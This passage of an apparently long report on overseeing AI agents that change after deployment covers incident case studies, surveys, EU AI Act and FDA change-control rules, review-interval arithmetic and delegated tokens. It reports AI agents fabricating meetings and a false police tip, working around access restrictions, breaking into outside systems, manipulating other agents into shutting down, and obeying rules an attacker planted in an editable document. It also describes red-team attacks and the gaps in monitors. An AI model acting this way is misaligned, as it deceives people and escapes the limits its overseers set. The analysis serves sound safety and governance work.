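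The shop's range of goods changed. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and the agent began selling what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without looking up costs, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying many cubes to sell for less than it had paid. The agent needed no new permission for this, since it could already choose stock and set prices. The apparent drift may only reflect the change in customers' requests, since the agent might have sold a cube below cost on its first day if anyone had asked. A request for a tungsten cube in the initial review would have shown whether the agent behaved this way from the start.

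The strangest change lasted about a day. On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, and it later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, where it supposedly learnt that somebody had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. It gave employees this explanation and returned to normal.

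The agent's behaviour changed while its permissions did not, and people noticed within hours because they were talking to it. Anthropic could not explain why the episode began or why the agent recovered. Because the recovery was so quick, this was a short disturbance rather than a lasting change in the agent's tendencies. Periodic testing can easily miss such disturbances. A single test on a random day of that month would have had roughly a 1 in 30 chance of catching this one.

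### The shop's second phase

Anthropic then kept changing the shop's setup, so the effect of each change can't be determined. *Project Vend* (2025), its report on the shop's second phase, describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), revised instructions and new tools, including a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Afterwards, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Anthropic says customers had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from them. Anthropic could have separated these causes by repeating a fixed set of customer requests after each change.

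The chief executive agent was meant to limit the shop agent's generosity. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more than discounts did. Anthropic observes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. A company that has one agent approve another's actions should expect the same problem if both use the same model.

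The two agents had their own Slack channel, and staff sometimes discovered only in the morning that the agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". These chats became possible only when Anthropic opened the channel, so the shop agent's change in behaviour followed a new permission rather than gradual learning. Although every message was permitted, Anthropic eventually stopped the chats with firmer instructions.

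Anthropic deliberately gave the agent no way to pay suppliers, so it had to consult a person before each purchase. This limited its spending but did not stop it from making commitments. When an employee proposed a contract for onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead, and another employee had to tell them that an American law from 1958 bans such contracts.

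### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents in a more hostile setting than the shop, whose customers were colleagues having fun. Twenty AI researchers were invited to spend two weeks trying to break the agents. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, using the OpenClaw platform, and had an email account and access to one of two servers on the chat service Discord. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had been set up by its owner, but other people could also write to it.

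The agents had an unrestricted command line and could edit any file in their workspace, including the instructions that the model read on every turn. In the earlier notation, an agent could rewrite everything in θ except the model. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, so their eleven case studies give no failure rates. The last case study took place after the two weeks had ended.

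| What happened | Access involved | Lasting change in the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wiped its own mail setup to protect a stranger's secret | Command line | No |
| Agents ran commands for strangers, and one handed over 124 email records | Command line, mailbox | No |
| An agent disclosed emails containing bank and medical details | Mailbox | No |
| Two agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days | Chat, scheduled jobs | Yes, a new skill and a permanent job |
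| A stranger's emails filled a mail server and made memory files grow | Incoming email, memory | Only in the size of the memory |
| A supplier's service cut off answers on politically sensitive topics | None | No |
| An agent accused of breaching privacy deleted memories and agreed to leave the server | Memory, chat | Yes, partly reversed by its owner |
| An impostor had an agent delete its files and reassign control of itself | Memory, instructions | Yes |
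| One agent taught another how to download research papers | Chat | Yes, a useful one |
| An agent followed rules in a document that a stranger could edit | Memory, chat, email | Yes |
| An agent emailed a false accusation to all its contacts | Email | No |

Apart from the supplier's truncated answers, the cases marked "No" involve agents that had too much access and barely distinguished their owner from anyone else. One agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in an email, but disclosed it when the stranger asked for the whole email. There is no reason to think it would have acted differently on its first day. Under Okta's rule, a search returns only what both the agent and the requesting user may read, so the stranger would have received nothing.

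To start the nine-day conversation, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages and always add a question. The agents then designed a "coordination protocol" and saved it as a new skill, and one of them scheduled a job to check for messages indefinitely. This is a mild case of drift, in which a request to chat grew into a standing project. The researchers started the exchange on purpose, so the nine days do not measure a delay in detection. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens, or some 6,700 a day, while each agent was also set to run a routine check every 30 minutes. This suggests that an alarm based on cost could miss such an exchange.

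Another request, to monitor a file, left two scripts running on the server with no stopping condition. An expiry date on the scripts could have ended them, but companies usually put the date on the agent's credentials, which outlast most tasks.

Most detection times from this trial mean little, because the people causing the trouble were also watching for it, but two are informative. The false accusation came to light within minutes, when people who had received it contacted the researcher responsible for it. In the privacy case, the agent spent more than an hour promising to leave the server before its owner reversed the decision with one message.

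An agent's own reports were a poor way to detect problems. The agent that wiped its mail setup reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website.

### Rules and warnings that spread between agents

The clearest case of harmful drift in the trial began with a friendly proposal:

1. A researcher who did not own the agent suggested that they write a "constitution" for the Discord server together.
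2. They kept the text in an online document that the researcher could edit, and the agent saved a link to it in its memory.
3. The researcher later added "holidays", on which agents should behave in particular ways, and a list of banned members.
4. When the researcher reminded the agent to check the date, it read the document and followed the new rules.

On "Agents' Security Test Day", the agent tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server, including members of the research team. Without being told to, it shared the link with another agent, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

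An attacker caused this drift, but the company's controls would have detected no more than if the agent had changed by itself. The agent's permissions and the link in its memory stayed the same. A fingerprint that covered the memory would have changed when the agent saved the link, but later edits to the document would not have changed it. Saving a copy of the text instead of the link would have kept those edits from reaching the agent. A company could also forbid agents to take standing instructions from documents that outsiders can edit, though it would need a program outside the model to enforce this.

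Other agents changed for the better through the same kind of channel. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner told them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared Discord channel. Doug warned Mira that the researcher was making the same requests to both of them and seemed to be probing their file systems. Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests from that person. That promise may not last, since the shop agent's promise about discounts did not. But a company that closed the channel to stop bad rules from spreading would also lose warnings like Doug's.

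Sharing a channel also caused a simpler failure. One agent mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and publicly posted its source code to compare the two. Another agent correctly identified the mistake but did not intervene. The confusion lasted about six minutes and ended without human help. It arose from a fault in how the channel labelled messages, and the agent's behaviour had not drifted.

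The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused more than 14 variations on a fake administrator's command, and another refused to forge the sender of an email. But a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Several researchers tried to pass as an agent's owner and failed, but the attack worked in a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempts. A one-time assessment that stopped after those failures would have wrongly found the agent secure.

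### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's own test agents have also taken unintended actions on real websites outside the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

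According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder with a Philadelphia police form for tips from the public. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

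The model's instructions banned it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything and making destructive submissions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they did not rule out submitting forms. A false witness statement is arguably destructive, but the instructions left that judgement to the model. A technical limit would have been safer. For example, OpenAI's Codex can restrict an agent to requests that fetch information. This would block most web form submissions, which use a different type of request.

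This was not drift. The failure arose in a single test run, from a task that combined open web access with incomplete instructions. It then went unnoticed because neither side was looking. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, which was

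13 days in July + 31 in August + 28 in September = 72 days

after the model sent it. Anthropic published its report 11 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This removes the permission regardless of what the model might do next. It also makes the evaluations less realistic, because they cannot show how an agent would behave on a real website.

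### Searching the logs afterwards

Another group of incidents took even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The fault was therefore in the network access, and the models did not have to drift to cause harm.

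Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. The scan missed a group of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January.

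Anthropic then searched much more widely:

1. It collected about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work.
2. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
3. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic published this result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip. The tip does not contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less severe than a break-in. But it does show that a search designed for break-ins offers little assurance about other kinds of harm. The tip was harmful only because of its content, since submitting a form is an ordinary use of a website.

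The same limit may apply to monitoring while an agent works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For the behaviours it covers, this could cut a delay of months to almost nothing. But the classifier might well not have blocked the police tip, since that model was supposed to have internet access and was not trying to escape.

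### OpenAI's controls after July 2026

Containment and monitoring also failed at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems.

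OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the later measures. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before its staff can use a research model, and another before release.

The halt is fast compared with the expiry of a token. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would complete three or four more actions before it stopped, compared with up to 360 during the life of a one-hour token. The number grows with the number of agents, so a thousand agents at that pace would take about 3,500 actions. More importantly, the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. The full time for which a harmful agent keeps working is

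time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

It took 72 days for anyone to notice the police tip. A faster halt would have made no difference, because the model had finished the task long before then. Fast halts help most with harm that continues after someone notices it, such as an attack that lasts for hours.

The reviews are tied to changes in who uses the model. This is better than a single initial assessment, because a model that is safe enough for a few researchers may not be safe enough for the public. But an agent can also change while its users stay the same, as the agent with the editable constitution did, and a review triggered by wider use would not detect that change.

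### What companies report about their own agents

Surveys cover far more organisations than these trials and incidents, but in much less detail. *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), by the not-for-profit Cloud Security Alliance, is based on 285 responses from IT and security professionals, collected online in September and October 2025. The Alliance discloses that Strata, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

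In a Cloud Security Alliance survey with 285 responses, 21% of respondents (about 60 people) said their organisation keeps a list of its agents that updates in real time, and 32% said it keeps one that does not. Another 32% said their organisation plans to build a list within a year, 8% said it has none and 9% were unsure. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error for the 21% figure would be about 5 percentage points either way. That margin does not account for any differences between people who choose to answer a survey on agent security and those who don't.

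In its *State of AI in the Enterprise* report for 2026, the consulting firm Deloitte also gives a figure of 21%, but for the share of companies that "report having a mature model for governance" of autonomous agents. It says that 74% of companies plan to deploy such agents within two years. GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents* gives the sample as 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries. They ranged from directors to top executives and were involved in their companies' AI projects, according to TechIntelPro's *Deloitte 2026 AI Report* (2026). Deloitte sells advice on adopting and governing AI, so it has a commercial interest in the gap it reports between deployment plans and governance.

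The larger sample reduces the random error to about 1.4 percentage points, but the meaning of "mature" is a bigger source of uncertainty. One executive may call a committee and a written policy mature, while another may reserve the word for checks that run before every action. The respondents also help lead the projects they were judging. Some of the remaining 79% may have no agents yet, so that figure should not be read as the share of companies running agents without controls.

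Two other surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance asked about failures. In one, funded by Zenity, which sells security software for AI, 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% said they had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. An agent that opens a folder that an administrator shared by mistake has exceeded what the company intended but not what the system allowed. The 53% may therefore include many cases of badly set permissions, and it does not show how many agents had changed since approval.

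The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published the other survey, commissioned by the security company Token Security, in April 2026. It found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems, 65% had experienced agent-related incidents in the past 12 months, and 61% had suffered data exposure as a result. The 61% could be a share of all respondents, in which case nearly every organisation with an incident had data exposed, or a share of those with incidents, in which case about 40% of all respondents did (0.65 × 0.61). The gap between the two surveys' incident rates, 47% and 65%, is another reason not to treat either as a precise estimate. Different samples or definitions of an incident could explain the gap.

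The Token Security survey also shows how unreliable confidence can be. PointGuard AI's *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, a blog post by a company that sells AI security software, adds that 68% of organisations believed they had strong visibility of their agents. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least

68% + 82% − 100% = 50%

believed this and had also discovered agents they did not know about. Some of them may have been right by the time they answered, because finding an unknown agent takes a degree of visibility. The survey cannot show how many agents were still undiscovered.

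The same problem tends to make detection look faster in surveys than it is, because respondents can report only the incidents they know about. In the Zenity survey, detecting and responding to incidents took hours or even days, compared with 72 days for the police tip and six months or more for the January break-in. If somebody had asked the Philadelphia police on 1 September whether an AI agent had sent them false information, they would have said no, and the tip would not have counted as an incident.

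## One-time risk assessments in law and standards

Companies often learn late, or never, what their agents have done, so much depends on what they establish before an agent starts work. A review beforehand can record what the agent is for, the worst it could do with its permissions, how it behaved in tests and who is responsible for it. The worst case depends on the access scope, so that finding holds until the scope changes. The test results describe the agent with the memory, tools and model it had when tested, so they can become outdated as it adapts. Risk assessments usually combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and for an adaptive agent the estimate of severity stays valid much longer than the estimate of likelihood.

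An agent's stated purpose can go out of date even if the agent stays the same. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff use it to summarise applicants' CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates. The assistant now contributes to hiring decisions, although nobody decided to introduce a hiring system and its owner may not have approved this use.

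### When EU law requires a second assessment

The strictest rules of the European Union's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, including those for certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Before such a system goes into use, its provider (roughly, the company that develops it) must do a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and other matters. Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the provider does this itself for most of the listed uses, without an outside body. The rules would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not Soto's research agent, because drafting market briefs is not a listed use.

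The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change made after release counts as one if

- the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it, and
- it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

*Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the EU AI Act, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of substantial modifications. It sets a lower bar than the Act's definition because it includes changes that "may affect" compliance. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding, so it is unclear what a provider must do about a change whose effects nobody has measured.

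Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, since anything beyond them could create new risks.

The Act requires providers to monitor their systems between assessments. Under *Article 72*, as published by activeMind.legal, they must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate its "continuous compliance". The European Commission's *Recital 155* links this duty to the risks of systems that keep learning, and recommends that providers consider interactions with other AI systems where relevant. A provider that assessed an agent once and then ignored it would therefore break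 the Act even if the agent never underwent a substantial modification.

None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the original general date as 2 August 2026, so the delay for the listed uses is 16 months. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to the listed uses. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

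Agents already in use when the rules start to apply are covered only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recital in the original Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the definition of a substantial modification depends on what was foreseen in the initial conformity assessment, and an older agent never had one. Its provider cannot easily show that the agent's learning was planned, and a regulator has no approved version to compare it with.

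### A new memory, a new tool and a new model

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs (a case adapted from Schnurr), and the vendor assessed the agent when its memory was empty. After some weeks, the agent saves a note that managers rarely interview people with long career gaps, and it starts ranking such applicants lower. This could put parents and carers at a disadvantage.

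It isn't clear whether a saved note is a change to the system or data that the system processes. Schnurr leaves a similar case open, in which a retailer's staff adjust the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page. This may change the risk even though no code or training data has changed. The definition of a substantial modification depends on a change's effects, which is a reason to count the note if it alters how the agent treats different groups.

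The vendor might reply that it declared the memory in advance. Whether this is enough depends on what "pre-determined" means. If the vendor only has to describe the memory system, the exception covers every note the agent will write. If the vendor must also determine in advance how much the agent's performance may change, a note that moves the rankings outside that range requires a new assessment. The second reading fits the text better because the exception mentions performance as well as the system. It is also far more demanding, since the vendor would have to keep measuring the rankings as the agent adds notes.

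The question is more pressing when an agent writes its own tools. Schnurr lists added tools, new data sources and revised system prompts among the changes that may alter a system's risks. If the agent writes a script that puts CVs into a common format, the script probably affects none of the requirements. A script that searches for applicants' social media accounts adds new data and a new function, and would very likely require reassessment unless the vendor had planned for it. The agent could write and use either script within a single task, long before anyone had decided whether it required reassessment. To comply, the vendor would have to hold back each new tool until a person had approved it or it had passed a test.

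It is also unclear who would have to do the reassessment. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This rule works when the retailer's engineers add a feature, but when the vendor's agent writes a tool from the retailer's data, each company can say that it modified nothing. Similarly, Schnurr considers the rule for systems that become high-risk through a change of purpose "not well-suited" to an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

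If the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the initial one anticipated such a replacement. The model's supplier could cause the same change by revising the model without notice, and the vendor would not know there was anything to assess. According to Schnurr, the Act contains little on how companies along the supply chain should notify one another of modifications. It does require suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and help they will provide, and the 2026 amendments add fines for breaching this duty. A vendor can use that agreement to demand notice of changes.

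A provider can reduce the number of reassessments by describing a wide range of future changes at the start. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it shifts the burden of reassessment along the supply chain before any change occurs. But a provider that describes a wider range needs more evidence that the system is safe throughout it. Medical device regulators have the most experience with this problem.

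### Approving a range of changes in advance

Manufacturers of medical software in the United States can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Both the 2024 and August 2025 versions of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* describe a plan with three parts. One lists the planned changes, another sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without applying again for each one.

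Suppose the device is a program that flags suspicious moles in photographs, and its plan allows retraining on new photographs from the same types of camera. An update goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer checks that the plan lists this kind of change.
2. It retrains the model in the way the plan prescribes.
3. It tests the new model on photographs that took no part in the training, usually from different clinics, against pass marks fixed in the plan.
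4. If the model passes, the manufacturer releases it, records the change and informs users as the plan provides. If the model fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

Let the pass marks be 90% of dangerous moles flagged and 80% of harmless ones left alone (the numbers are invented). A version that scores 93% and 82% may go out. A version that scores 95% and 76% may not, even though it finds more cancers. In the notation used earlier, with θ′ for the updated system, the manufacturer may release it if

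type of change ∈ C and m(θ′) ∈ R

where C is the list of permitted changes, m(θ′) is the measured performance and R is the approved range. The FDA authorises C, R and the method of measuring m. It does not have to see θ′.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Every change must keep the device within its intended use, because the agency thinks the safety of most changes of use would be hard to judge in advance. A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. Manufacturers have accepted these terms, and Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its main review routes.

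*Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, published by Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen in Science in 2019, argued that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment and less on the changes a manufacturer expects to make. Freezing an algorithm doesn't keep it reliable, because patients and hospital practice change around it. The argument applies to AI agents too, as the renamed calendar field in Xu and colleagues' experiments showed. But monitoring detects a harmful update only after it has reached somebody, and only if someone learns that the output was wrong. A biopsy shows whether the mole program was right. There may never be a comparable check when a research agent omits conflicting evidence from a brief. The FDA's plans combine both approaches, with testing before release and the option of monitoring afterwards.

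### How acceptable updates add up to a bad one

Testing each update does not guarantee that quality holds over a long series of them. Because measurements are noisy, a tester usually accepts an update that is no more than some small margin worse than the version it replaces. If the margin is one percentage point and the first version is right 90% of the time, the tenth update may be right only

90 − 10 × 1 = 80%

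of the time, although every update passed. Statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be about as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied it for medical software in the journal Biometrics in 2021. In their simulations, quality regularly crept down under simple approval rules, while rules that limited the total number of wrong approvals prevented this and still let most good updates through.

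Comparing every update with the original version prevents losses from accumulating, because no accepted update can then be more than one point below 90%. American law has a similar safeguard for devices that reach the market by showing equivalence to an earlier device. The manufacturer must compare the new device with the earlier one as it was before any changes under the earlier device's plan. A changed version can be used for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

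A fixed standard still leaves the problem of luck. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing the test, and an agent produces 20 bad updates, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

assuming the tests are independent. An agent that rewrites its memory after every task could reach 20 attempts in a morning.

The AI Act has no explicit rule against creep, where many small updates together amount to a substantial modification although none is substantial on its own. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking for this periodically. The suggestion suits agents well, because most of their changes are small. The check would need a stored copy of the approved agent, or at least of its test results, and the supplier may have withdrawn the original model by the time of the check.

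Creep can also occur between systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital program that scores patients' risk before surgery receives an update that its change plan covers. A second program uses the score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. Both now receive scores with a different distribution from the one their makers tested, so the alarms may get worse although nobody changed them. Each program has a valid assessment, and none has undergone a substantial modification.

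### Why an agent's range is hard to specify

The mole program does one task with one kind of input, and each case has a correct answer. An office agent may handle hundreds of kinds of task, many with no agreed measure of quality. Even where a failure is easy to recognise, testing takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than 1% of tasks of one kind, a company needs 299 test runs without a single failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For 50 kinds of task it needs

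50 × 299 = 14,950 runs

and the results apply to one version of the agent. Repeating the test after each of 100 updates would take about 1.5 million runs.

The list of permitted changes is also difficult to write. A manufacturer knows that it will retrain its model on new photographs, but a company that deploys an agent with a memory does not know which rules the agent will write. Part of the agent's purpose is to find rules that nobody thought of. The FDA is willing to consider updates that software makes automatically, but says they are more complex and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them. It also asks for an explanation if devices at different sites will change in different ways. Agents with separate memories are designed to change differently, so after a month a company with 40 such agents has 40 different systems to compare with one set of test results.

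A further problem is that nobody may have assessed a general-purpose agent for a particular purpose. Schnurr points out that the rules on modification assume an assessed baseline, which general-purpose systems usually lack.

A range of permitted changes is practical when the agent's job is narrow. For a customer service agent, a company could permit new notes about products and delivery times, but require a person to approve any note that mentions refunds, discounts or identity checks. Each night, it could test the agent with that day's memory on 300 fixed requests, and restore the previous day's copy if the agent granted a refund it should have refused. This plan would probably have caught the refund habit in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. It would help much less with a research agent, where the harmful note might be about which sources are worth reading.

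### Official guidance on agents

Official guidance for companies recommends continuing to check AI systems after the first assessment. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, covers AI in general. It calls for monitoring systems in production and reviewing them periodically, and lets each organisation decide how often. NIST's 2026 concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents, by Booth and colleagues, consists mostly of questions, so it doesn't yet include guidance on what a company should do when an agent's memory changes.

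Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) went further in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and access before deployment, test the agent, introduce it gradually, and keep monitoring and testing it in use. It also warns that people overseeing a usually reliable system come to trust it too much, and advises companies to check that human approvals are still effective.

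In 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies issued security guidance that recommends starting with low-risk tasks, extending an agent's use in stages and reassessing it as threats develop. Reviews at the start of each stage, like OpenAI's before wider access, miss changes in an agent during the stage, so a company also needs the regular checks that NIST and IMDA ask for.

All three documents are voluntary. A company that approves an agent once, records the approval and never reviews it again falls short of all three, but it breaks no rule unless a law or contract requires more. Criticism of one-time assessments therefore applies to this practice, and to procedures that record a review date without requiring a check of what has changed since. The documents leave companies to decide how often to reassess an agent, which is the hardest decision.

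### The price of looking again

A simple model shows what that decision depends on. Suppose a review costs C, harmful changes occur at an average rate of λ per day, each causes damage of h per day until a review finds it, and reviews take place every T days. A change falls halfway between two reviews on average, so the total cost per day is roughly

C/T + λ × h × T/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2C / (λh))

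If a review costs £2,000, a harmful change happens every 200 days on average (λ = 0.005) and the damage is £100 a day, the best interval between reviews is √8,000, or about 89 days. If the damage is £10,000 a day, the interval falls to about 9 days. These values are invented, and no company has good figures for λ, but the square-root relationship is still useful. It means that an agent that can do a hundred times as much damage should be reviewed ten times as often, and that a company that cuts the cost of a review to a quarter can afford twice as many.

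The formula assumes that every review finds the problem, and review fatigue undermines that assumption. If a reviewer catches a harmful change with probability q, the average time until discovery is

T/2 + T × (1 − q)/q

If careful reviews every 90 days catch nine harmful changes in ten, a harmful change goes uncaught for an average of 55 days (45 waiting for the first review, plus 10 because reviews sometimes miss it). If hurried reviews every 30 days catch only one in five, the average is 135 days (15 + 120). Tripling the number of reviews can therefore leave a harmful agent running for more than twice as long, if the extra work leads reviewers to approve changes without checking them properly.

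Frequent reassessment also discourages improvement. Schnurr argues that too broad a definition of substantial modification would make companies afraid to update their systems, and that routine changes should not normally count. His paper was part of a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, which received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, who would benefit from a narrow definition. His argument still holds for security repairs, which a company should not delay for a month while it assembles documents.

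A second assessment need not repeat all of the first. Under the European Commission's guide to product rules, on which the AI Act's idea of substantial modification draws, a manufacturer does not have to redo tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This avoids a lot of testing when an agent gains a tool for one task, because the company can test that task and the permissions the tool uses. It avoids much less after a change to the model or to a widely used memory. No one would have listed the refusal of harmful requests as an aspect affected by ordinary software repairs, yet the coding agent refused fewer such requests afterwards. A company should therefore run the same small set of safety tests after every change, whatever its purpose.

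## Tracing authority and responsibility through a chain of agents

Tests of a single agent reveal little about a request that passes through several. Suppose Maria in sales asks her assistant, agent A, whether customer 4471 has overdue invoices. A passes the question to agent B, which handles finance requests. B passes it to agent C, which writes a database query and reads the invoice database. Maria and the three agents form a delegation chain, the series of people and agents through which a request and its authority have passed. If C reads records it had no reason to read, the company has to find out who asked for them, whose permission applied and which agent to repair. How much it can find out depends largely on the credential that C presented.

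### What the database can record

The simplest arrangement is a service account, a single login that all three agents share. The database then has no record of which agent sent a query or for whom. Under impersonation, C presents a token that identifies it as Maria. This can limit C to what Maria may read, but the log records C's queries as hers. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that both workarounds destroy the record of who acted. A delegated token separately names Maria and the agent acting for her, and can list the agents that handled the request earlier.

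| Credential | What the database can log | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | "finance-agents" read invoices | The account's, whoever asked |
| Impersonation | Maria read invoices | Maria's, or part of them |
| Delegated token | C read invoices for Maria, after A and B | Those the token gives C to act for Maria |

### How token exchange builds the chain

Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, sets out a standard way to create delegated tokens. The document, also known as RFC 8693, is a finished standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An agent sends a token it holds to the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, and receives a new one for the next step. Maria's request could travel like this:

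1. Maria signs in, and A receives a token that lets it act for her.
2. A sends the server this token and proof of its own identity. The server returns a token for use with B, which names Maria as the subject and A as the actor.
3. B receives A's request with that token and exchanges it for one to use with C. The new token names B as the actor and A as an earlier one.
4. C exchanges the token it received from B for one that works at the database.

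In simplified form, the last token contains these fields:

```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-C",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-B",
      "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" identifies the person whose authority the token carries, and the outermost "act" identifies the agent now using it. Each earlier agent is nested one level deeper.

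Under the standard, a system that receives the token must consider only the top-level fields and the current actor, here C, when deciding whether to grant access. The earlier agents, A and B, are "informational only". The database can log that the request came through B, but it may not refuse the query for that reason. Any restriction that A or B should impose must therefore already be in the top-level fields, usually the scope, when the token reaches the database.

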